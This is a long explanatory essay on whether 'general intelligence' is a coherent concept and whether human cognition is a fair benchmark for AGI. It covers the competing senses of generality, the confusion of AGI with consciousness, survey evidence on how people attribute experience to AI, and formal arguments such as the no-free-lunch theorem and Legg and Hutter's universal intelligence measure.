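# Is "general intelligence" a coherent concept, and is human cognition a meaningful benchmark for AGI?

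## What the question asks

General intelligence is the ability to handle many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. The phrase comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and he proposed a common ability, "general intelligence", to explain this. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), some AI researchers in the late 1990s and early 2000s felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, and they used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to name its older ambition of building a broadly capable machine. An AGI is an AI system with general intelligence, but authors disagree on what that requires.

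OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In September 2026, the company welcomed the public to "the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Others reject the idea of general intelligence, including Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural."

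### Coherent, real, useful

A denial like Gopnik's could mean that the concept contradicts itself, that nothing in the world fits it, or that it is not useful as a measure. An argument for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. Nineteenth-century astronomers had a coherent concept of a planet inside Mercury's orbit, which they named Vulcan, but no such planet exists. No household has two and a half members, but town planners still rely on the average household.

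Asking whether general intelligence is real usually means asking whether a single inner capacity explains success at many tasks. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) separate that question from the question of scope. They define a system's generality as its expected performance over a range of tasks. If f(t) is the system's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q(t) is the probability that task t comes up, then generality is the sum of Q(t) × f(t) over all the tasks. Calculating this number doesn't require the further claim that intelligence is a hidden trait, some quantity inside the system that produces all the scores.

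In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that general intelligence is a unified capacity, but they still define it. On their definition, a system has more general intelligence the more kinds of goals it can reach by using information, and the more kinds of environments it can reach them in.

Evidence that a model solves puzzles well isn't enough to show that it is useful. Dhar and colleagues compared AI models' scores on the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI tests with their standing on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference, and found that people did not necessarily prefer the models with higher puzzle scores. This counts against using puzzle scores as a measure of broad competence, but not against the concept of broad competence itself.

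The most common complaint about general intelligence is that nobody can say where it begins. This is a complaint about vagueness, which philosophers distinguish from incoherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines vagueness as the possession of borderline cases. "Tall" is vague, since a man of 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not, but the word still has clear cases on both sides and helps someone looking for a friend in a crowd. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes research on how vague words can be informative without sharp boundaries. "Adult" is also vague, and many legal systems draw the line at the eighteenth birthday because courts need one, even though people mature gradually. According to the Stanford entry, however, someone who settles a borderline case by stipulation has changed the subject to something that merely sounds the same. A company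 that fixes a numerical threshold for AGI may likewise get a clear answer to a slightly different question.

"Tall" means little without a comparison, such as tall for a ten-year-old or tall for a basketball player. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "general" is incomplete in the same way. Suppose a system does well on one task and badly on another. It meets any reasonable standard of generality if all the weight is on the first task, and fails if all the weight is on the second. So in his view, a claim that a system is general is neither true nor false until someone specifies the range of tasks, the weight on each and the resources allowed.

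Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there are countless goals and environments, and that no weighting of them is more correct than the rest. On that account, "general" is more like "athletic" than "tall". There may be no fact about whether a sprinter is more athletic than a weightlifter, but both are more athletic than someone who never exercises. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

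### Four meanings of "general"

The term "general intelligence" is vague, and it also has several distinct senses. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) lists definitions based on correlated test scores, success across diverse environments, and efficiency in acquiring skills. These three senses matter, as does an extreme fourth that requires success at everything, and each has its own test.

On one reading, general intelligence means universal success, where there is no possible task at which the system would fail. The nearest formal idea is universal intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, scores an agent on how well it does across all computable environments (those a computer program could generate), with simpler environments counting for more. Even a very simple agent earns some score, but no finite system succeeds across the whole range. If "every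 task" includes the halting problem (deciding, for any program, whether it will ever stop running), then no algorithm can pass, as Majumdar points out.

General intelligence can mean adaptability, the ability to become competent at a new task with a little practice. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, taking into account the system's prior knowledge and experience. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can build a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but hardly learns.

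Breadth is the number of tasks, across a wide and stated range, at which a system is already competent. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind sorted AI systems into "narrow" and "general" on this basis. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to a two-way split and proposed five grades, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out. Breadth differs from adaptability, the ability to learn new tasks, so Majumdar gives them separate axioms. His breadth axiom requires success on most tasks in the stated range, and his adaptivity axiom requires success on most of them after limited practice.

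In psychology, general intelligence is based on correlation: within a group, those who do better on one kind of test also tend to do better on the others. Krakauer (2026) remarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that debates about AI have largely ignored this sense. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across people, a finding known as the positive manifold. The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that accounts for much of this shared variation, typically 40 to 60 per cent of the total variation in scores. These correlations describe a group and can't be calculated from one person's scores alone.

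### A calculator, a chess engine, a child and an AI model

The four tests give different verdicts on the same things.

| | Universal success | Adaptability | Breadth | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | No | No | Nothing to measure |
| Chess engine | No | No, though its training method may adapt | No | Probably, within chess |
| Ten-year-old child | No | Yes | Yes, at a modest level | Yes, among people |
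| GPT-6 Astra (AI model, 2026) | No | Yes in new games; the score varies with the setup | Yes, for work at a computer | Yes, among earlier models |

The calculator fails on adaptability and breadth. Correlation cannot be calculated for it because all working calculators get the same sums right and score zero on everything else, so their scores do not vary. Krakauer has the same problem with AI models, because a test can no longer contribute to the analysis once the leading models approach full marks on it.

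Whether a game-playing program counts as general can depend on whether "the system" means the training method or the finished player. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The training method adapts to each game, but *Learning to Play* (2026) treats the result as three specialised systems with nearly the same design, since a network that has learned Go cannot play chess. Psychologists use "general" in a different sense, based on correlation between abilities. Chess engines would probably be general in that sense, because stronger engines would tend to do better at openings, tactics and endgames alike, even though they can do nothing but play chess.

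A ten-year-old can follow a story, find the way home, invent a game and comfort a friend, though mostly not as well as an adult. Gopnik describes young children as flexible, fast learners but poor long-term planners, and she takes this as a sign that different abilities trade off against one another. The ten-year-old does well on adaptability and breadth but falls far short of general intelligence under OpenAI's charter definition, which also requires a high level of performance at paid work.

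GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the hardest of the four to place. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in an unfamiliar game without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the aim. Astra scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96 per cent of the levels, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026). It did so in a custom test setup (the software around a model that controls what it can see, remember and do), which let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. In the standard setup, which discards the reasoning after every move, it scored 62.7 per cent. People playing a new game remember what they have just tried, so the higher score seems the fairer guide to what the model can learn within a game.

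The test is weaker evidence about learning outside games. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026), its organisers warned that closed puzzle worlds do not capture the open-ended complexity of real life. The conclusion also changes if all of a model's training counts as practice. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet (*AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, 2026).

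Astra can do many kinds of work, such as filling out forms, researching a topic, working in a spreadsheet and building a website. It scored 59.3 per cent on a test of realistic office tasks. Krakauer gathered scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, all older than Astra, and found a positive correlation between every pair of the eight tests with enough data. Part of that pattern must come from newer models being better at everything.

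### How well, how widely, by what means

Much confusion comes from using "human-level", "general" and "human-like" interchangeably. "Human-level" describes how well a system performs, "general" how wide a range of tasks it can handle, and "human-like" whether it works the way people do. According to Musser, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers level and generality independent. A pocket calculator beats any person at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the earliest large language models wrote clumsily but were already general. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term AGI, also regards the idea as separate from any particular human characteristics.

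Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish two kinds of likeness to human intelligence. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as people do, and inwardly familiar if it also works by the same underlying mechanisms. A chatbot may be outwardly familiar without being inwardly familiar. Morris and colleagues deliberately left mechanisms out of their scheme and graded systems by what they can do. Their table, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts, rates performance and generality separately, so the chess program Stockfish can rank at the top for performance and at the bottom for generality.

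In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use humans as the benchmark because they consider humans the only existing example of general intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) likewise treats human capabilities as a key reference point for both breadth and performance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt Hendrycks's reasoning, since apes presumably have general intelligence too and nobody proposes them as the standard. Majumdar doubts that "human" is a definite standard, because people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools. His objection is strong against the bare phrase "human-level" but much weaker against a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions. Even with a baseline for every task, a system may score far above some and below others, so no single level would describe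 it. Researchers call such an uneven profile "jagged".

### Two charges

One criticism of the concept is that people confuse it with consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness means having experiences, and none of the four tests mentions it. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now say "AGI" mean superhuman intelligence or are wondering whether the machine has a soul. Metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, may be one source of the confusion. Morris and colleagues do require it, and it includes abilities such as knowing when to ask a person for clarification. An observer can test for these without settling whether the system feels anything.

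The other charge is that humans are not general either. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that it is circular to define generality by what humans can do and then treat humans as the model of it. In their view, evolution made humans very good at adapting within a limited range of tasks, and humans feel general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Yann LeCun, a co-author, had already made the point in public. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. If "general" means succeeding at everything, neither humans nor any other finite thing is general. If it means breadth or adaptability, whether humans are general is an empirical question.

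Several kinds of evidence bear on the two charges. The way researchers and companies use the term shows whether claims about consciousness accompany it. Theorems about learning and computation establish which senses of "general" no mind or machine could satisfy. Correlations among test scores bear on whether a common ability underlies many different performances. Brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare others also test that idea, as do the talents of other animals. Comparisons of people and machines on the same tasks show how much a human baseline shifts when the conditions change. Contracts and public announcements that depended on the word "AGI" provide further evidence, because somebody had to decide whether it applied.

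## Is general intelligence being confused with consciousness and self-awareness?

### The first definitions

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, he meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take over almost any job in industry or war that calls for human intelligence. Gubrud added that these systems did not have to work like a brain or be conscious.

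Ben Goertzel had not heard of Gubrud's paper when he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book of research papers. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but soon preferred it to the alternatives. The name also resembles psychology's general factor in human test scores, which inspired the concept, according to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*.

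The preface to Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) describes AGI, "loosely speaking", as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. A program could have self-understanding without experience, for instance by keeping an accurate record of its own abilities and limits. The opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, is harder to interpret without experience, because it describes the goal as a program that controls itself and has its own thoughts, worries and feelings. That description gives some support to the view that the idea of AGI included an inner life from the start.

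Not everyone in the book shared this view. In a chapter also available as the Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence*, Peter Voss defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, on a scale that runs from thermostats and molluscs up to people. In *Introduction*, the first chapter of a later collection, Wang and Goertzel describe the subject of AGI research as a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas, without mentioning self-understanding or feelings. Goertzel helped to write both this description and the earlier account, so he probably saw an inner life as something he hoped to build rather than as part of what the word meant.

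### How "strong AI" changed its meaning

The older term "strong AI" is a more likely source of confusion. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used it for the claim that a computer with the right program really has a mind and understands things. He contrasted this with "weak AI", the claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, which he accepted.

Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Most readers infer that he didn't eat it, and Schank's programs could make similar inferences. Searle then imagined himself alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching some symbols to others. He knows no Chinese, but by following the rules he writes answers as good as a native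 speaker's. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because he does everything the computer does and still understands none of the Chinese.

Some critics replied that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not know what the symbols meant. Philosophers disagree about whether that answer succeeds, but the question of AGI doesn't depend on it, because Searle already granted that the man's answers are perfect. "Strong AI", in his sense, is the claim that a suitably programmed computer would actually understand, and his main concern was understanding rather than felt experience.

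Within a few decades, other writers were using the term to describe performance. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson wrote of "strong AI" or "human-level artificial intelligence" and proposed that such systems should be able to do people's paid jobs, as Goldfeder and colleagues note. Goertzel and Pennachin also used "strong AI" as another name for AGI in their 2007 preface, in a passage about how long it might take to build. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry, however, "strong AI" still refers to the view that a machine's intelligent behaviour could be real thought. So a reader who learns that AGI is the same as strong AI, and then looks up strong AI, may reasonably conclude that an AGI must have a mind in Searle's sense.

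This history may help explain Blaise Agüera y Arcas's complaint to Musser in September 2026 that some people who say "AGI" are really asking about a soul or consciousness. He has a stake in the matter, because a consciousness requirement would undermine an argument he made in 2023 with Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford. They argued that AGI had already arrived because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. His remark is also an impression, and he gave no count of how many people talk this way.

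### What people believe about AI and experience

The best evidence on whether people link ability with consciousness comes from a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) defined subjective experience as having a first-person point of view, with perceptions and feelings. They asked which of 13 tasks an AI system could do as well as a skilled human only if it had subjective experience. About 420 members of the public and 280 researchers answered for each task. The table gives ten of the results.

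| Task | US adults who think it requires experience | AI researchers who think so |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
| Act as a fair judge | 61% | 33% |
| Write a complex book | 56% | 34% |
| Make a film that resonates | 51% | 30% |
| Act as a teacher | 38% | 23% |
| Develop a scientific theory | 31% | 25% |
| Chat convincingly online | 31% | 21% |
| Make a blockbuster film | 27% | 19% |
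| Write a bestselling book | 26% | 16% |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 20% | 10% |

Fewer than a third of the public thought that scientific theory required experience, while two thirds thought that therapy did. If people equated intelligence with consciousness, scientific theory would be near the top of the table. People were also more likely to think that experience was necessary when the question was about depth rather than commercial success. The share rose from 26 per cent for a bestselling book to 56 per cent for a complex one, and from 27 per cent for a blockbuster film to 51 per cent for one that resonates. People seem to believe that some work requires feeling, particularly work that involves other people's feelings.

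Dreksler and colleagues did not ask what people mean by "AGI", so their survey can't show how many would include consciousness in the definition, but it suggests how a dispute might start. Someone who believes that general intelligence includes being a good therapist, and that a good therapist must be able to feel, will conclude that an AGI must be conscious. That conclusion rests on a belief about therapy rather than a confusion between two words. The belief may be false, and evidence about how well unfeeling systems do therapy would bear on it. For each of the 13 tasks on the list, researchers were less likely than the public to think that experience was necessary, and no more than half of them thought so for any task.

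People also separate thinking from feeling when they judge a real system. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults in the summer of 2024 to rate ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. ChatGPT averaged 59 on the ten states that concerned intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and memory, and 12 on the other ten, which included happiness, fear and guilt. A statistical analysis sorted the ratings into the same two groups, partly because the researchers had chosen the states to represent those groups. Ratings of consciousness correlated with ratings of feeling but only weakly with ratings of intelligence.

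Participants also decided which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answer after seeing advice they believed came from ChatGPT. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who rated it as more conscious did not. This suggests that participants distinguished between the two qualities.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that one in five US adults in 2023 believed some AI systems were already sentient. In Colombatto and colleagues' sample, 57 per cent gave ChatGPT at least some chance of being conscious. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), a survey of 123 people, the figure was 91 per cent for AI in general. Much of the difference between these figures comes from how the researchers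 counted. The higher ones include everyone who chose anything above the bottom of the scale, and half of Colombatto and colleagues' participants gave ChatGPT 6 or less out of 100. None of these figures shows that people believe AI is conscious because it is intelligent.

Chatbots seem conscious more often because of how they talk about themselves than because of how much they seem to know. According to *AI models as consciousness attributors*, an earlier survey found that emotional expression and reflection on one's own thinking matter more than apparent knowledge, though respondents differed, and the same cue sometimes made a chatbot seem less conscious. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* lists "I might be wrong" among the phrases that strengthen the impression. It also describes the best-known case, in which a Google engineer claimed in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot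 was sentient because it seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and its own self-awareness. Google rejected the claim. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, in which people often describe their inner lives, so a model can produce such descriptions whether or not it has an inner life.

### Experience, access, a self-model and metacognition

"Conscious" and "self-aware" can refer to at least four different things. A student who feels nervous in a mathematics exam has phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is something it is like to be her. She also remembers a formula, which she can use to solve a problem and could repeat aloud if asked. In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block named this availability of information for reasoning, report and action "access consciousness". He argued that people often explain access and then believe they have explained experience. A language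 model that reads a contract and answers questions about it has at least a loose form of access, but that doesn't show whether it experiences anything.

The student knows that she is quick at algebra, slow at geometry and too short-sighted to read the clock. This is her self-model, a representation of what she is like and what she can do. She uses metacognition when she notices that an answer looks wrong and checks it, or when she leaves a question blank because she would only be guessing.

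An examiner can test a student's self-model by asking which questions she expects to get right and comparing her predictions with her marks. The same test works for a machine. A developer can ask an AI system which of a hundred programming tasks it will complete and then have it try them all. A robot can predict whether it will fit through a gap and then try. The evidence is the accuracy of the prediction, so a chatbot's eloquence about its own nature doesn't count. Nobody has an equivalent test for phenomenal consciousness. Dreksler and colleagues' respondents were unsure whether people could recognise it in an AI system, giving a median probability of 60 per cent that they could.

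### Does general intelligence require experience?

The tests suggest that general intelligence and experience are separate questions, but some people argue that experience is essential to intelligence. On one version of this view, a machine without experience only simulates intelligence, however well it performs. Goldfeder and colleagues describe this position and set it aside because no test could prove it false. Its defenders could reply that a claim may be true without being testable. But people who disagree about it could still agree on all the tasks a system will complete or fail, so the disagreement has no bearing on breadth or adaptability.

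The claim that general intelligence requires consciousness is more useful if it means that conscious experience performs some function nothing else could. A machine without experience would then fail at certain tasks, so the claim could turn out to be right or wrong.

Kyambadde argues in a thesis that felt states give human intelligence its ability to direct itself, and that AGI research has largely ignored them. A hungry person needs no instructions to look for food, a bored person finds something else to do, and pain quickly changes anyone's priorities. On this view, a machine without such states would have only the goals its designers gave it, and its symbols would have only the meanings people assigned to them.

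However, the question in the thesis is how a machine could replicate the *roles* of felt states, and another mechanism might fill those roles. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low, and few people think it feels hungry. Managing dozens of conflicting needs over many years is much harder than monitoring one battery, but nobody has shown that it requires feeling. Choosing one's own goals is also different from being able to reach many kinds of goal, so an assistant that acts only on request could still be general in the sense of breadth.

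Arguments about the body face a similar reply. Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, proposed that a truly capable machine should be able to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Goldfeder and colleagues use his test to argue that language alone is not enough for intelligence. This is a fair objection to calling a system general because it can do office work, if the stated range of tasks includes physical ones. But a robot's body may be enough to make coffee, so the test gives no reason to think that the body must be alive.

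Some believe the connection between intelligence and the body goes deeper, because people learn what "heavy" or "hot" means by lifting and touching things. People who become completely paralysed keep their general intelligence, so a working body isn't necessary from moment to moment. But they learned these words while they could still move, so language models are a better test. They have never lifted anything, yet they can handle a wide range of tasks in text. A defender of embodiment can reply that the models' understanding comes from the writing of people with bodies. That may well be true, and it would help explain how the models got their abilities. But they would still have those abilities, just as a historian can know a great deal about ancient Rome from other people's accounts.

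The argument from integration is harder to answer. According to Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them at once. Solving an unfamiliar problem often requires several of these processes to work together, and the broadcast lets them do so. So if the theory is correct, flexible intelligence in humans depends on the same mechanism as consciousness.

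This might also hold for machines. If every system that solves unfamiliar problems has to broadcast information in this way, and broadcasting is all there is to consciousness, then every AGI will be conscious. Both conditions are controversial. Many philosophers accept that broadcasting explains access consciousness but doubt that it explains experience. Even if both conditions were true, the link to consciousness would be a discovery about general intelligence, not part of its definition. Similarly, almost every animal with a heart also has kidneys, but having kidneys is not part of the definition of a heart.

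Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole. Two computers could therefore give identical answers to every question but differ in how conscious they are, because their circuits are built differently. On this theory, intelligent behaviour doesn't establish consciousness.

Blindsight offers evidence that intelligence can operate without experience. Some people with damage to the brain's main visual area say they see nothing in part of their field of view. When researchers ask them to guess where a light is there, or which way a line tilts, some do far better than chance. This suggests that the brain can use information to guide a response without the person having any experience of it.

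But blindsight is a limited example. Patients usually need prompting before they use the visual information, and it guides them much more crudely than ordinary sight would. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that they may have faint conscious vision that they are reluctant to report. Even on the usual interpretation, blindsight shows only that people can make some visual judgements without experience. That counts against the claim that every intelligent act requires experience, but it doesn't show that a whole general intelligence could do without it. People may still need experience for their most flexible thinking, though it wouldn't follow that machines need it too.

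### What remains of self-awareness

It is reasonable to expect a general intelligence to have an accurate self-model and good metacognition. Someone learning an unfamiliar job has to notice mistakes, recognise when a method isn't working and know when to ask for help. A system that couldn't do this might still be competent at many tasks it had already learned, so metacognition matters more for adaptability than for breadth. Google DeepMind's framework includes metacognition as one of ten faculties. Whether the system has subjective experience is a separate question. It is important for ethics, because a machine that can suffer may deserve protection even if it is not very intelligent.

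Scoring rules offer a simple way to test metacognition. Suppose an exam gives one point for a right answer and none for a blank, and deducts *c* points for a wrong answer. If a student has probability *p* of being right, answering will earn her *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average. She should answer only if this is positive, which happens when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If the penalty is one point, she should answer when she is more than 50 per cent sure. If it is three points, she should be more than 75 per cent sure, and if there is no penalty, she should always guess. To follow this rule, she has to estimate how likely she is to be right and act on the estimate.

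An AI model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer will lose points on an exam that penalizes mistakes. This is an observable weakness in metacognition, and a model with broad abilities can still have it, much as a brilliant colleague can be unreliable because he never admits to being unsure.

A wrong answer doesn't show why the model guessed. The model may have had no signal that its answer was doubtful, or it may have had one but been trained in a way that rewarded guessing anyway. Many tests score a wrong answer the same as a blank, so guessing is the best strategy on them.

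Researchers can separate these explanations by asking a model how confident it is in each answer and then changing the penalty for mistakes. If it monitors its own knowledge well, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence will be right. If it also controls its behaviour well, it will leave more questions blank as the penalty rises. In March 2026, however, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* listed metacognition among the abilities that existing benchmarks cover poorly.

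## Formal arguments about whether any mind can be general

The claim that humans also lack general intelligence led to a public argument in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. He had already told an audience in Paris in February 2025 that Meta preferred the name "advanced machine intelligence" because AGI was "kind of a misnomer", according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

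Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, he granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is likely to meet, but argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called brains and large AI models "approximate Turing Machines", after the idealised computer Alan Turing described in 1936, which has unlimited memory and can carry out any computation.

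Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues answered in February 2026, denying that they had confused the two ideas. They argue that humans have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to learn every computable task. They support this with an argument about chess, a claim about the number of possible functions, and the "no free lunch" theorem about learning.

### The best chess player in the world

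Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess player of all time, so his play is a fair guide to how far human talent and practice can go. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that he is not good at chess, because computers play far better and it is no longer hard to write a program that beats him. They argue that he seems good only because other people are so much worse. On the podcast, LeCun explained that strong play requires exploring a huge tree of possible moves and replies, and that human memory is too small for this.

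This shows that humans play chess poorly compared with what is possible, but generality is about the range of things a system can do. If only near-perfect play counted as being able to play chess, no human could play it, and most chess programs couldn't either, since better programs have overtaken them.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter use chess to make nearly the opposite point. They argue that if the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until its engineers reworked it. Hassabis gave LeCun a similar answer, saying it was amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

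The Carlsen argument does refute a stronger claim, that a person can learn any task to any standard. Carlsen has presumably come close to the limit of human chess ability, which is well below what a laptop can do. Goldfeder and colleagues add that some animals have abilities people lack, such as echolocation. But one player's limit in one game can't show how specialised humans are, which is a question for biology and psychology.

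### Counting functions

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that the space of possible functions is so vast that a brain can represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of it. A function here is a rule that gives an output for every possible input. Suppose each input is a set of answers to yes-or-no questions, and the output is yes or no. Two questions have four combinations of answers, which allow 16 possible functions. Three questions allow 256, and ten allow about 10^308, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

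A memory of *B* bits can store at most 2^*B* different functions. For 20 yes-or-no questions, a complete table has 1,048,576 entries, one for each combination of answers. A device with half that many bits of memory could represent only one function in every 2^524,288. For 100 questions, the table would have more than 10^30 entries, too many for any existing computer to store. So the claim that the brain can represent only a tiny fraction of possible functions is correct, but it applies equally to every physical machine, including any that LeCun hopes to build.

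For almost all of the missing functions, the answer for one input has nothing to do with the answer for any other, so the only way to represent the function is to store the whole table of answers. Lacking them is like a library lacking random strings of letters, since it may hold an infinitesimal fraction of all possible strings and still have every book that anybody wants to read.

The fraction is practically zero for an ant, a person and a supercomputer, so it is a poor measure of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues make a better point when they mention tasks that have a pattern but that people handle badly, such as statistical inference with a very large number of variables. Those are real blind spots, but we can't learn how many there are by counting functions.

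### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems apply when every possible function is equally likely. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. For learning, the result is that all learning rules do equally well, on average, at predicting cases they have not seen.

A small example shows why. Suppose each day is either dry or wet, and a learner sees Monday's weather and must predict Tuesday's. There are four possible functions from the two days to dry or wet. The table shows how four prediction rules do on each.

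| Monday, Tuesday | "Same again" | "The opposite" | "Always dry" | "Always wet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, dry | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Dry, wet | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Wet, dry | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Wet, wet | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Each rule is right in two of the four cases. If the cases are equally likely, every rule scores 50 per cent, because Monday's weather contains no information about Tuesday's.

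Now suppose that weather tends to persist, so that there is a 40 per cent chance of two dry days, a 40 per cent chance of two wet days, and a 10 per cent chance of each of the two mixed cases. "Same again" then scores 80 per cent and "the opposite" scores 20, while the other two rules stay at 50. "Same again" is now the best rule because its built-in assumption, that weather tends to persist, is correct.

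The theorem therefore rules out a learner that beats all others whatever the world is like, but not one that does well at a great many tasks in a world with regularities. If every function were equally likely, nothing could learn, and a dog that had burnt its nose on a stove would have no reason to avoid the stove tomorrow. Animals do learn, which is good evidence that functions are not all equally likely. Majumdar rightly concludes that learning always depends on some prior bias towards certain kinds of task, but a bias such as "nearby things tend to be alike" or "the future tends to resemble the past" can be useful in cooking, medicine and engineering.

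Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each shrinks to nothing, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it. This is a separate argument, because the theorem holds even for a learner with unlimited energy. The energy argument also assumes that effort spent on one task does little for the others, but the same effort spent learning to read makes someone better at following recipes, checking contracts and enjoying novels.

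They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, but they point to "negative transfer", where tasks compete and performance suffers. They also cite AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein shapes by specialising in that problem, and they doubt that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry could match a specialist at either. They may be right, but a general system doesn't have to beat every specialist, and how much real tasks have in common is an empirical question.

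Hassabis and LeCun thus agree about the theorem but disagree about whether a mind that specialises in the regularities of the actual world should be called general.

### A formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure covers every computable environment and still escapes the theorem, because it does not treat them as equally likely. They start from an informal definition, that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a sum:

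Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is anything that chooses an action in response to what has happened so far, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. *Universal Intelligence* gives the example of a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Rewards replace instructions, as in experiments with animals, because an agent may not understand language.

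V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even this term depends on a choice about time. Suppose one agent quickly settles on a method that earns 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid fixing a time limit by requiring that the total reward in any environment never exceed 1, which makes the timing of rewards part of the environment.

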